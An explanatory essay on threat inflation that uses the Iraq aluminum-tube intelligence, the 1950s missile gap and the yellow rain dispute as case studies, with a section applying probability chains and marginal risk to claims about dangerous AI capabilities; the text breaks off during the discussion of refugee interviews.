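# Recognizing threat inflation in claims about dangerous AI capabilities

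## What threat inflation is and how a claim of danger is built up

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Political scientists use the term mainly for foreign policy. In one of the older cases, American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The term entered popular use with the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. It can also apply to claims about artificial intelligence, such as the claim that a chatbot will let amateurs make biological weapons or that a new model is too dangerous to release. The opposite error, threat deflation, is presenting a danger as smaller, more distant or less certain than the evidence supports.

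The most detailed definition comes from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, an article on how President George W. Bush's administration argued for the Iraq war. Kaufmann counts four things as threat inflation. The first is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. The second is a pattern of worst-case claims about largely unrelated questions, since a fair analyst would expect at least some of the answers to be less alarming. The third is a double standard for evidence, in which reports that point to danger are accepted more easily than reports that point away from it. The fourth is circular reasoning. Officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had forbidden weapons, and then treated the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

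In the 2009 essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation more briefly as an attempt by elites to create concern that goes beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify." The word "attempt" implies a purpose, which Kaufmann's four tests do not strictly require.

### Who counts as disinterested?

Thrall and Cramer concede that several of their own contributors find the definition imperfect. It requires someone to do a disinterested analysis, which is hard to do. Realists, who explain what states do by power and uncertainty, doubt that anyone can say at the time which estimates fall outside the plausible range, because intentions are hidden and estimates always vary. What looks like exaggeration afterwards may have been a reasonable disagreement about a worst case. In practice, most information about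 security threats comes from governments or from analysts with ties to them, according to a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington. The people who know the most usually have a stake in the assessment, and disinterested analysts often can't see the evidence.

This quarrel rests on four explanations of why inflation happens, which Thrall and Cramer sort by where in the process it begins. Realists think it begins with uncertainty. Leaders who can't read a rival's intentions prepare for the worst, and may exaggerate to prepare the public too. Psychological explanations begin with how people handle information. Mental shortcuts and the wish to protect past decisions can lead officials to exaggerate while believing what they say. Explanations from domestic politics focus on incentives, since elections, budgets and careers can all reward people who promote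 a threat. Constructivists, who study how societies come to share their beliefs, think national identity and history shape what people regard as threatening before they see any particular evidence.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case, but they point to different remedies. Better intelligence would help a leader who is honestly unsure, but would have little effect on one who gains from the alarm. The Cato chapter firmly favors incentives as the explanation. It argues that scholars are too quick to blame misperception, partly because leaders who misperceive threats would need scholars to correct them.

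The definition is still useful, but "disinterested" has to describe a way of reading the evidence rather than a type of person. A disinterested reader applies the same standard to reports on both sides.

Inflation also differs from lying, though a liar may well inflate. The Cato chapter gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story can be true, but the listener comes away with a false idea of the danger because the speaker has left out only the probability. A planner who openly states that the worst case is unlikely, then explains what to do if it happens, is not inflating the threat. An honest error is also different from inflation, because it is a fair reading of the evidence that turns out wrong.

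Whether a claim was inflated therefore depends on what the people making it knew, or could have found out, at the time, and the outcome alone cannot settle it. Before inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, Kaufmann writes, many experts thought it likely that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programs. They were wrong, but the mistake was reasonable because chemical and biological facilities are easy to hide and Iraq had deceived inspectors before. President Bush went further in September 2002, stating as fact that Iraq possessed such weapons. A Defense Intelligence Agency report circulating at the time had found no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons. Bush's claim was inflated because it was more certain than the evidence justified, and this would have been true even if soldiers had later found chemical weapons.

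### The aluminum tubes

One unusually well-documented episode from the same debate shows, from start to finish, how a piece of evidence became a public claim.

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order from a trader in Baghdad to a factory near Hong Kong. Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with a wall 3.3 millimeters thick, and cost about $15. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for almost any purpose, so the roundabout way Iraq bought them was not by itself evidence that it was building a bomb. Jordan seized the first shipment, of roughly 2,000 tubes, at the request of the United States.

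The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind that a bomb needs. In its first report to senior officials, on April 10, 2001, it said the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." The Energy Department, which builds centrifuges and runs the American nuclear weapons complex, objected the next day, according to a New York Times investigation published in October 2004. It said the tubes were too narrow, too heavy and too long, and it questioned why Iraq, if this was a secret bomb project, was haggling over the price with suppliers around the world and wasn't shopping for the other parts of a centrifuge.

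Within weeks the department's experts had a better explanation. In 1996 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear sites, had examined tubes at an Iraqi plant that made small artillery rockets. Those tubes matched exactly in alloy and dimensions, at 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick.

The CIA was not persuaded, and it had reasons. Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than ordinary rockets seemed to need, and their dimensions resembled a publicly available centrifuge design from the 1950s. The CIA also had apparently independent support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's designated experts on conventional weapons, which judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets.

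The presidential WMD Commission had full access to the files, and its 2005 *Case Study* reported that the Army center's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002, the CIA turned down a proposal from one of its officers to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because the agency had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq cared, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then nothing Iraq could say or do would have counted against the theory.

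The commissioners concluded that the critical facts were "known or knowable," though the analysts did have a reason for their suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered an Iraqi nuclear program much larger than the agencies had estimated. That looks like a case of threat deflation, although Kaufmann thinks the earlier estimates were roughly right. The commission blamed analysts for becoming so sure that Iraq was pursuing weapons again that they stopped testing the hypothesis, not for starting from it.

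### How the doubt got lost

The Energy Department had put its doubts in writing by the summer of 2001, but they gradually disappeared. On March 12, 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials received two CIA reports that cited the tubes as evidence of a revived centrifuge program. Neither report mentioned that the leading centrifuge experts disagreed, according to congressional officials who had read them and spoke to the Times. The WMD Commission found that the CIA did tell policymakers about the dispute on other occasions, while also telling them that every agency agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges.

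The public claim left out even that much doubt. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, told CNN (2002) that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs." The CIA's written position that year was weaker: the tubes were "most likely" for centrifuges, and some in the government thought otherwise. Rice's staff had heard about the experts' doubts almost a year earlier. Two senior officials told the Times that Rice knew before the broadcast that there was a debate, but learned of the rocket explanation only afterwards. The claim was inflated even if, as their account suggests, she did not lie.

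A month later the intelligence agencies set out their joint position in a National Intelligence Estimate. Roughly ten agencies decided it by vote, with one vote each, and Albright notes that agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those that had some. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration published part of the estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, by Kaufmann's count, which stayed secret until July 2003.

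However, not all the dissenters rejected the larger claim that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. In the Office of Intelligence's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note of September 13, the Energy Department's analysts judged that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but that other signs suggested Saddam Hussein did intend to revive the program. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both claims. An official who read the whole file in the autumn of 2002 could fairly have believed, with moderate confidence, that some program was under way, but could not fairly have said that the tubes proved it.

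On March 7, 2003, before the war began, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei presented his inspectors' findings in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, his teams had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. They could also explain the puzzling requirement that the tubes be so precise. Iraq had copied the rocket from a few imported samples, the copies had worked badly, and one committee after another had changed the specifications. The American teams that searched Iraq after the invasion came to the same conclusion about the tubes and found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991.

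### Why open debate did not correct the claim

The correction was public before the invasion. Albright's research institute had revealed the experts' dissent in the autumn of 2002, Warrick (2003) questioned the claim in *The Washington Post* the following January, and ElBaradei spoke roughly two weeks before the invasion began. Yet support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003, and in one poll 69 percent of Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, though no intelligence agency thought so.

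Kaufmann gives five reasons why the marketplace of ideas failed before the Iraq War. In theory, this marketplace protects democracies because opponents, reporters and independent experts expose bad arguments for war. First, the administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq's ambitions against its neighbors to whether it could deter an attack on American soil. Many people who had been confident about containment were not confident about deterrence. Second, the administration controlled which intelligence became public. Third, a president has more authority on national security than any critic. Fourth, the institutions that should have pushed back were weak. A study of two weeks of television news in early 2003 counted 393 quoted sources, of whom more than half were American officials and only 4 percent were skeptical Americans. Fifth, the attacks of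 September 11, 2001, had left the public ready to believe in new dangers.

Kaufmann grants that nobody can predict the future from one case, but he regards the first four as built into the American political system, so he warns against confidence that such failures won't happen again. Ronald Krebs disagreed in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). He attributed the failure mostly to the September 11 attacks and very little to the structure of the presidency. He argued that large, recent, frightening events come to mind easily and lead people to focus on what is possible and neglect how probable it is. In his view, Democratic politicians mostly kept quiet because the attacks had left them without a winning argument, not because the administration had convinced them. They could say that Iraq probably had no bomb program, but after the attacks that was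 not enough to win the debate.

In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), a Duck of Minerva blog post about the exchange, the political scientist Daniel Nexon found Krebs's argument largely persuasive but identified its weak point, which is how easily the fact that opposition failed can be mistaken for proof that it had to fail. Critics who were better organized or made different arguments might have done better, and a single case can't rule that out.

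Kaufmann's account also needs correcting. He lists the CIA among the agencies that doubted the centrifuge theory, but the CIA was its chief advocate. He also denies that the errors came from mistakes by the intelligence agencies, but on the tubes they plainly did. He reports that officials pressed analysts to reach useful conclusions, but his evidence is press accounts with many unnamed sources. The WMD Commission interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials and found no evidence that political pressure had shaped their assessments, though as the Arms Control Association noted, it also described an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom." The part of Kaufmann's argument that holds up is about what officials did with the intelligence once they had it. That part bears on AI because a company that warns the public about its own unreleased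 model also decides which test results others see.

### From a capability to a harm

Everyone in the dispute agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts to treat the purchase as evidence of an actual program. But a possible use was far from an actual program, since Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 working centrifuges built from such tubes to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

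Claims about AI misuse can make the same jump. Suppose tests show that a model can find exploitable flaws in software. Several more things have to happen before this capability hurts anybody. The model has to give its user some uplift, meaning an improvement in performance over what the same person could do without AI, for example with a search engine and older tools. If the older tools find the same flaws just as fast, the uplift is zero, however impressive the test result looks. Somebody with access has to be willing to do harm and then attempt it, which many people who talk about it never do. The attempt has to succeed against defenders, who may have the same model. The resulting harm can range from a nuisance to a disaster, so a warning that quotes only the worst outcome has skipped the step of estimating how severe the harm is likely to be. The risk that the system adds to what existed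 before is called its marginal risk, and it is usually the number needed to make a decision about the system.

Leave scale aside, and five yes-or-no steps remain. The chance that all of them happen is the product

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If every step has a chance of 0.5, the product is about 0.03, or 3 percent. If every step has a chance of 0.9, it is about 0.59, or 59 percent. Two people who differ moderately at each step can end up nearly twentyfold apart, and neither will feel that they have said anything extreme.

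An alarming story can be much more likely than the average chances of its steps suggest, because the steps are not independent. A group skilled enough to get real help from a model is also more likely to try and more likely to succeed, and an easier tool may attract people who would otherwise not have bothered. Suppose half of all hostile groups are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of getting through each of the five steps, while the other half are clumsy and have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives about 3 percent. But the chance that a group picked at random gets through all five steps is about 30 percent, roughly ten times higher.

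The number of people who might cause harm also matters. If one group has a 3 percent chance of causing harm and a hundred such groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. A skeptic can also deflate a threat by splitting the story into more and more steps and giving each a modest probability, which pushes the product as close to zero as they like. The chain is useful for finding the step for which a claim offers no evidence.

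A base rate is how often something happens across cases of the same kind. A likelihood ratio is how many times as common a sign is among inflated claims as among accurate ones. A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information. If one claim in five is inflated (the base rate) and a sign is three times as common among inflated claims (a likelihood ratio of 3), then a claim with that sign has about a 43 percent chance of being inflated. That is reason to examine the claim more closely, but not to dismiss it.

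A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. People can prevent a harm because they were warned of it, so the absence of harm does not prove that the alarm was false. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned of, or that nobody acted on despite a warning. Unless the evidence improves, reducing false alarms generally means accepting more misses. How probable a harm must be to justify a precaution depends on how bad the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

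## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city and which no defense of the time could stop. Secret intelligence estimates contributed to this belief, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign, but it was wrong. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in place than the United States during the supposed gap.

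American estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961 shrank as that date approached. In December 1957, intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, they put the current number at 10 to 25, which was still too high. CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter give the final count for mid-1961 as four in their internal history, which appears in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

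The Soviet Union had a missile that flew well. Analysts went wrong when they inferred what the Soviet Union would build from what it could build, and the CIA has since released enough of its files to show how they made this mistake.

### Where the number 500 came from

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. American agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. They then moved the estimate forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (December 1957). By "ready" they meant up to ten prototypes with trained crews.

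Their main evidence was four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put Sputniks into orbit. One dissenter, the deputy director for intelligence of the military's Joint Staff, thought the other two had also been satellite tests and that actual ICBM testing had not begun. The forecast was still only slightly early, since the first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960.

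The forecast of how many missiles would follow rested on far less evidence. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the special estimate issued that December, defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles and then considered whether the Soviet economy could afford one. Analysts estimated the cost of several versions, including one with the missiles on 50 trains of more than a hundred cars each and another with them in underground sites hardened against nuclear attack. The estimates ranged from $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, which the analysts thought the Soviet Union could pay. They concluded that it could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

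This was a feasibility study. The analysts wrote that they had picked the figures arbitrarily and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a program. They also had no direct evidence of preparations for mass production or of launch sites. But they admitted this only in the full discussion, and the agencies also circulated the conclusions separately. Someone who had only the conclusions would read that the Soviet Union wanted a substantial force "as rapidly as possible," that substantial meant 500 missiles, and that 500 was feasible within three years of the first ten. Together, those statements amount to a prediction that the analysts had no evidence for.

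The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the number to an earlier scare over bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers, and Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The official forecast soon reached 500 bombers, roughly the number that American targeting studies suggested a Soviet attack would need. CIA economists refuted the forecast by reading tail numbers in photographs. They found numbers from 10 to 14 and from 20 to 24, but none from 15 to 19, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

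Kaplan argues that when the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". This is an inference, and the December estimate gives no origin for the figure. But it fits the fact that analysts abandoned the bomber forecast while still believing that Soviet leaders wanted, and would quickly build, a force large enough to cripple the United States.

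### Good evidence on tests, poor evidence on deployment

In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, reviewed them for the agency's leadership. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes his paper and a draft briefing note from February 14, 1961. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, dictated the note to prepare the CIA's director to face Congress.

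Kent was confident about testing. The agencies believed they had detected virtually every successful ICBM and space launch, and from these they could work out the missile's range, propulsion and likely warhead. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal," and wrote that "we would prefer to pass over it completely." Kent thought the analysts could have put off estimating a less important weapon, but had no choice but to give numbers for this one. Stoertz adds that defense planners were pressing for them.

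So the analysts filled the table with assumptions. The February 1960 estimate took its low figures from the output of one missile factory and its high figures from the output of two, although nobody had identified the factory. For both sets of figures, the analysts expected the Soviet Union to build about as many missiles as it usefully could. Analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a small number of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and to press on with better ones. The analysts had expected to see the SS-6 deployed because it was reliable in flight. But it was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each missile needed at least five large rail tank cars of propellant at its launch site.

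The pace of testing had already given some warning. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that built the Atlas, believed the number was much higher and took his case to Senator Stuart Symington, who took it to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier reasoned that a missile needs about twenty tests before anyone can rely on it, so a country about to deploy a hundred must have done more than six. His reasoning was sound, but the low count could equally mean that the forecast was wrong. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

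A panel of outside missile experts reviewed the same evidence in August 1959. The previous November, it had expected 20 to 30 further tests by the summer, but there were only 15. It concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still allowed for 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

### What it means to find nothing

By Stoertz's account, the estimators decided that their failure to find missiles in the field did not show that there were none. This is logically true, but finding nothing should still make a large deployment seem less likely, especially if the search was good. Suppose a large program and a tiny one start out equally likely, and a tiny one would leave nothing to find. If the search would miss a large program half the time, finding nothing lowers its probability from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the search would miss it only one time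 in ten, the probability falls to 9 percent.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and it often took a year or two to learn the scale of a new Soviet military program. Those were fair reasons for caution, but a large missile force would have been hard to hide. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved, and Inlow estimated that a force of 500 would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers. In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It could confirm only one, the already known test range, and rated none of the others "probable" and four "possible."

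The agencies read this record very differently. Their last estimate before the correction, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, appeared in June 1961 with formal dissents on both sides. The forecasts for launchers, with the later count underneath, were:

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
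| Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Later count | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs argued that the Soviets could not have deployed such a huge, rail-bound missile in any numbers without somebody noticing, so the near absence of evidence was itself evidence that there were few. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Soviet secrecy had hidden the program, and that the secrecy showed how much the missiles mattered. He suspected about twenty further areas, and if some turned out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them." Photographs showing no missiles at a suspected site therefore could not count against his position. Analysts made the same mistake with Iraq's aluminum tubes when they took an innocent explanation for a cover story.

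The State Department's intelligence bureau had a more defensible complaint. It wanted the estimate to include the largest force that the evidence could not rule out, which it put at 200 launchers, because presidents have to plan for bad cases. The trouble with the missile gap was that people kept repeating worst-case estimates without saying they were worst cases.

The differences mattered because the agencies thought about 50 launchers would let the Soviet Union hit each of the 25 largest American metropolitan areas, and about 100 would threaten the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers. The bombers might already be in danger if the main estimate was right, but not if the Army and Navy's figure was.

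### The British estimates

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, including data from U.S. radars in Turkey, but their ICBM estimates were closer to the truth. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a history of British intelligence on Soviet nuclear weapons, finds that British analysts generally assumed a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it. They also saw no sign of large-scale production. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his rockets, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee noted that he "frequently exaggerates." In a June 1959 paper, CIA analysts accepted his claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs.

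British intelligence also overestimated the Soviet ICBM force. In May 1959 the committee thought that even "hundreds" of Soviet ICBMs might be available by 1962. Its February 1962 forecast of 85 to 100 for 1963 was much better, but by then the committee had evidence from satellites and from a spy in Moscow. For most of the period its analysts also did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that could hit Britain. O'Daly finds that the British government canceled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, partly because of intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

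One possible explanation is that the British had less at stake. Their air force did not need a large Soviet ICBM force to justify its budget, and O'Daly sees little sign that such interests shaped their assessments. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the CIA had no missile program to fund, and its figure in the February 1960 estimate was also far too high.

### From secret estimate to campaign issue

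The gap that the public heard about came from a poor comparison between the missiles that the United States had scheduled (24 Atlases by 1960 and 65 by 1961) and the missiles that the Soviet Union might be able to deploy. The CIA did not publish its estimates or make this comparison itself, but people on both sides of the political argument did.

In November 1957 a committee appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower to study defenses against nuclear attack delivered the secret Gaither report. It reached the newspapers within weeks and increased public alarm. Columnists took up the theme, and one of them, Joseph Alsop, promoted the missile gap for years. In October 1960 Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviets would soon be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war." The Arms Control Association is fairly lenient about his numbers because the intelligence agencies had supplied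 estimates that they cut only later. But those agencies disagreed with one another, and Kennedy preferred the Air Force's higher figures to what administration officials told Congress.

Many people who repeated the figures did not know that the agencies disagreed. According to Kaplan, most Democratic critics in the Senate heard only the Air Force's version. So did the strategists at RAND, a research organization that worked largely for the Air Force, because the CIA stopped sending national estimates to contractors after 1958. To be careful, RAND's analysts checked whether their conclusions held if the Soviet Union attacked with 250 missiles, or even 150, instead of 500, but they did not know that some agencies expected about 50.

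The administration made things worse when it tried to be more accurate. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that, for the first time, the figures described what the Soviet Union would probably do rather than what it theoretically could do. This was an improvement, but Gates's predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. After two years of hearing what was possible, the senators were suspicious of a lower figure.

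Eisenhower doubted the gap. He had ordered an aide to find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had never appeared, and the answer made him wary of the missile forecast. He could not explain his doubts publicly without revealing the U-2 flights. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the real number mattered less than what Americans believed.

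### What corrected the estimate

Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960, on a flight whose targets included two suspected launch sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August, the first successful Corona spy satellite took their place, returning more usable film of the country than all the U-2 missions together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. By the summer of 1961, they had shown that many suspected sites were not missile sites or were still in early construction.

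Evidence also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain. In the spring of 1961 he told his handlers that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's great missile force hardly existed, though he warned that it would eventually. A footnote in the June estimate included a report that closely matches his account. In it, Soviet officers dismissed talk of "hundreds" of missiles as idle. Penkovsky's word alone was not enough to overturn four years of estimates, but with the photographs as well, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in September. Four days later Alsop published the gist of the new figures.

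By then several decisions were hard to reverse. After Sputnik the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. It had also arranged to station Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. Twigg and Scott (2000) write that Soviet ICBM development supplied "the context and pretext" for that deployment. Kennedy had won the election. His administration began to back away from the claim of a gap at a press briefing in February 1961, less than a month after he took office and seven months before the agencies corrected the estimate.

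### Were the estimates reasonable?

The CIA's own *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous." There are good reasons for this view. The Soviet Union was a closed police state that had just beaten the United States into space, and its leader was lying about its missiles. Western intelligence had also badly underestimated the Soviet nuclear program, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than expected. An analyst in December 1957 who refused to rule out a large missile force was reading the evidence fairly.

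The defense is weaker for February 1960. By then the agencies knew that testing was slow and that nobody had found a launch site outside the test range, and they had seen the bomber forecast fail for much the same reasons. They did lower their numbers, but Stoertz writes that they meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments." That would have made sense if the forecast had started from solid evidence, but it had started from a figure that its authors called arbitrary, so the agencies had little reason to stay close to it. A wide range with a low bottom end would have been honest. A floor of 140 launchers for mid-1961 implied more certainty than anyone had, so the estimate was inflated even if most of the people who signed it believed it.

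The dissenters deserve only some of the credit that hindsight gives them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low estimate of Soviet missiles, just as the Air Force stood to gain from a high one. Kaplan writes that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, so colleagues had some reason to discount another low number from his office. Their argument was a better reason to listen to the Army and Navy, because they set it out in writing in June 1961 and anyone with access to the file could have checked it.

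## Two accusations of Soviet biological warfare, one unsupported and one true

Most of the evidence about the missile gap stayed inside the government, but in two later disputes scientists outside the government eventually examined the evidence and reached opposite verdicts. Both disputes concerned the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ and toxin weapons. In March 1980 American officials accused the Soviet Union of hiding an accident at a germ weapons site in the city of Sverdlovsk, where dozens of people had died of anthrax the year before. In September 1981 they accused it of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with a poison that became known as "yellow rain." The Sverdlovsk charge was true, but there has never been good evidence for the yellow rain charge, which the United States did not withdraw.

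### The yellow rain charge

After communist forces took power in Laos in 1975, they attacked the villages of the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight them. Tens of thousands of Hmong fled to Thailand. Some described aircraft releasing a colored smoke or liquid, usually yellow, which sounded like rain on the roofs. They said people caught in it vomited, bled and sometimes died. Soldiers fighting the Vietnamese army in Cambodia told similar stories, and so did Afghan rebels after the Soviet invasion of 1979. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) puts the reported toll in Laos alone at 6,500 or more by the end of 1981.

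The symptoms matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, poisons made by molds that grow on grain, as the cause. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, then reported finding three of them on leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia. On September 13, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of three such poisons, and said they did not occur naturally in the region. The following February, the intelligence agencies wrote that their evidence of a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense" but that they found the case "thoroughly convincing."

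Other laboratories could not find the poison. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, trace essentially all the results that the government relied on to Mirocha's laboratory. Its highest reading, 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, came from a powder said to have fallen near Phu Bia, the mountain in Laos where refugees said most of the attacks happened. The U.S. Army's chemical laboratory and Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory, each tested part of the same sample and found no T-2, though they could have detected a few parts per million. The Army laboratory tested 251 samples from alleged attacks, including leaves and powder, and all were negative. Porton Down found no trichothecenes in about 70 samples, including 20 of blood, urine or tissue. Swedish and French defense laboratories found none either.

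Mirocha had some support. Joseph Rosen, a food chemist at Rutgers University, reported trichothecenes in a sample that ABC News had brought back, and both men reported them in tissue from a dead Cambodian fighter. But Mirocha's laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same poisons for years, and traces left on glassware can produce a false positive.

Defenders of the charge replied that the poison had broken down before the government laboratories looked for it. A Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But rapid decay would also make the original findings harder to explain, because Mirocha's laboratory received its most toxic sample seven months after the supposed attack. The blood tests had a similar problem. Army scientists who injected monkeys with T-2 concluded that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning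 for only about six hours, but most refugees gave blood weeks after they said they had been exposed.

### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Several governments then checked at least 100 samples of their own, and all the yellow spots and powders were mostly pollen. American officials disclosed the pollen in November 1982 and presented it as part of the weapon. Watson said the grains were the right size to carry the poison into the lungs, and called the result a "very clever, clever mixture." Analysts later explained away evidence that Iraq's aluminum tubes had an innocent purpose in much the same way.

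Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted that anybody would build a weapon this way and helped organize a meeting of government and university experts in April 1983. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Both findings made it unlikely that the spots came from a Soviet factory. When the group telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, he said that the spots were bee feces.

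Nobody at the meeting knew whether Asian honeybees defecated together in numbers large enough to look like an attack. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert went to find out. Near Chiang Mai they saw a large swarm leave its nests, fly almost too high to see and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. Bees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell, and the pollen grains in the ABC News sample were hollow. Chinese scientists had already traced a yellow rain to bees, after villagers in Jiangsu province feared in 1976 that it was poison from aircraft, but Western investigators didn't learn of their article until 1983.

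### What the refugees said

The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, but not for the sickness and deaths that refugees described. The accusation therefore depended heavily on the interviews, which American officials had conducted badly. When an Army medical team visited the camps in October 1979, its Hmong interpreters picked only people who said they had witnessed a chemical attack. The questionnaire began with a question about their health "prior to this incident."

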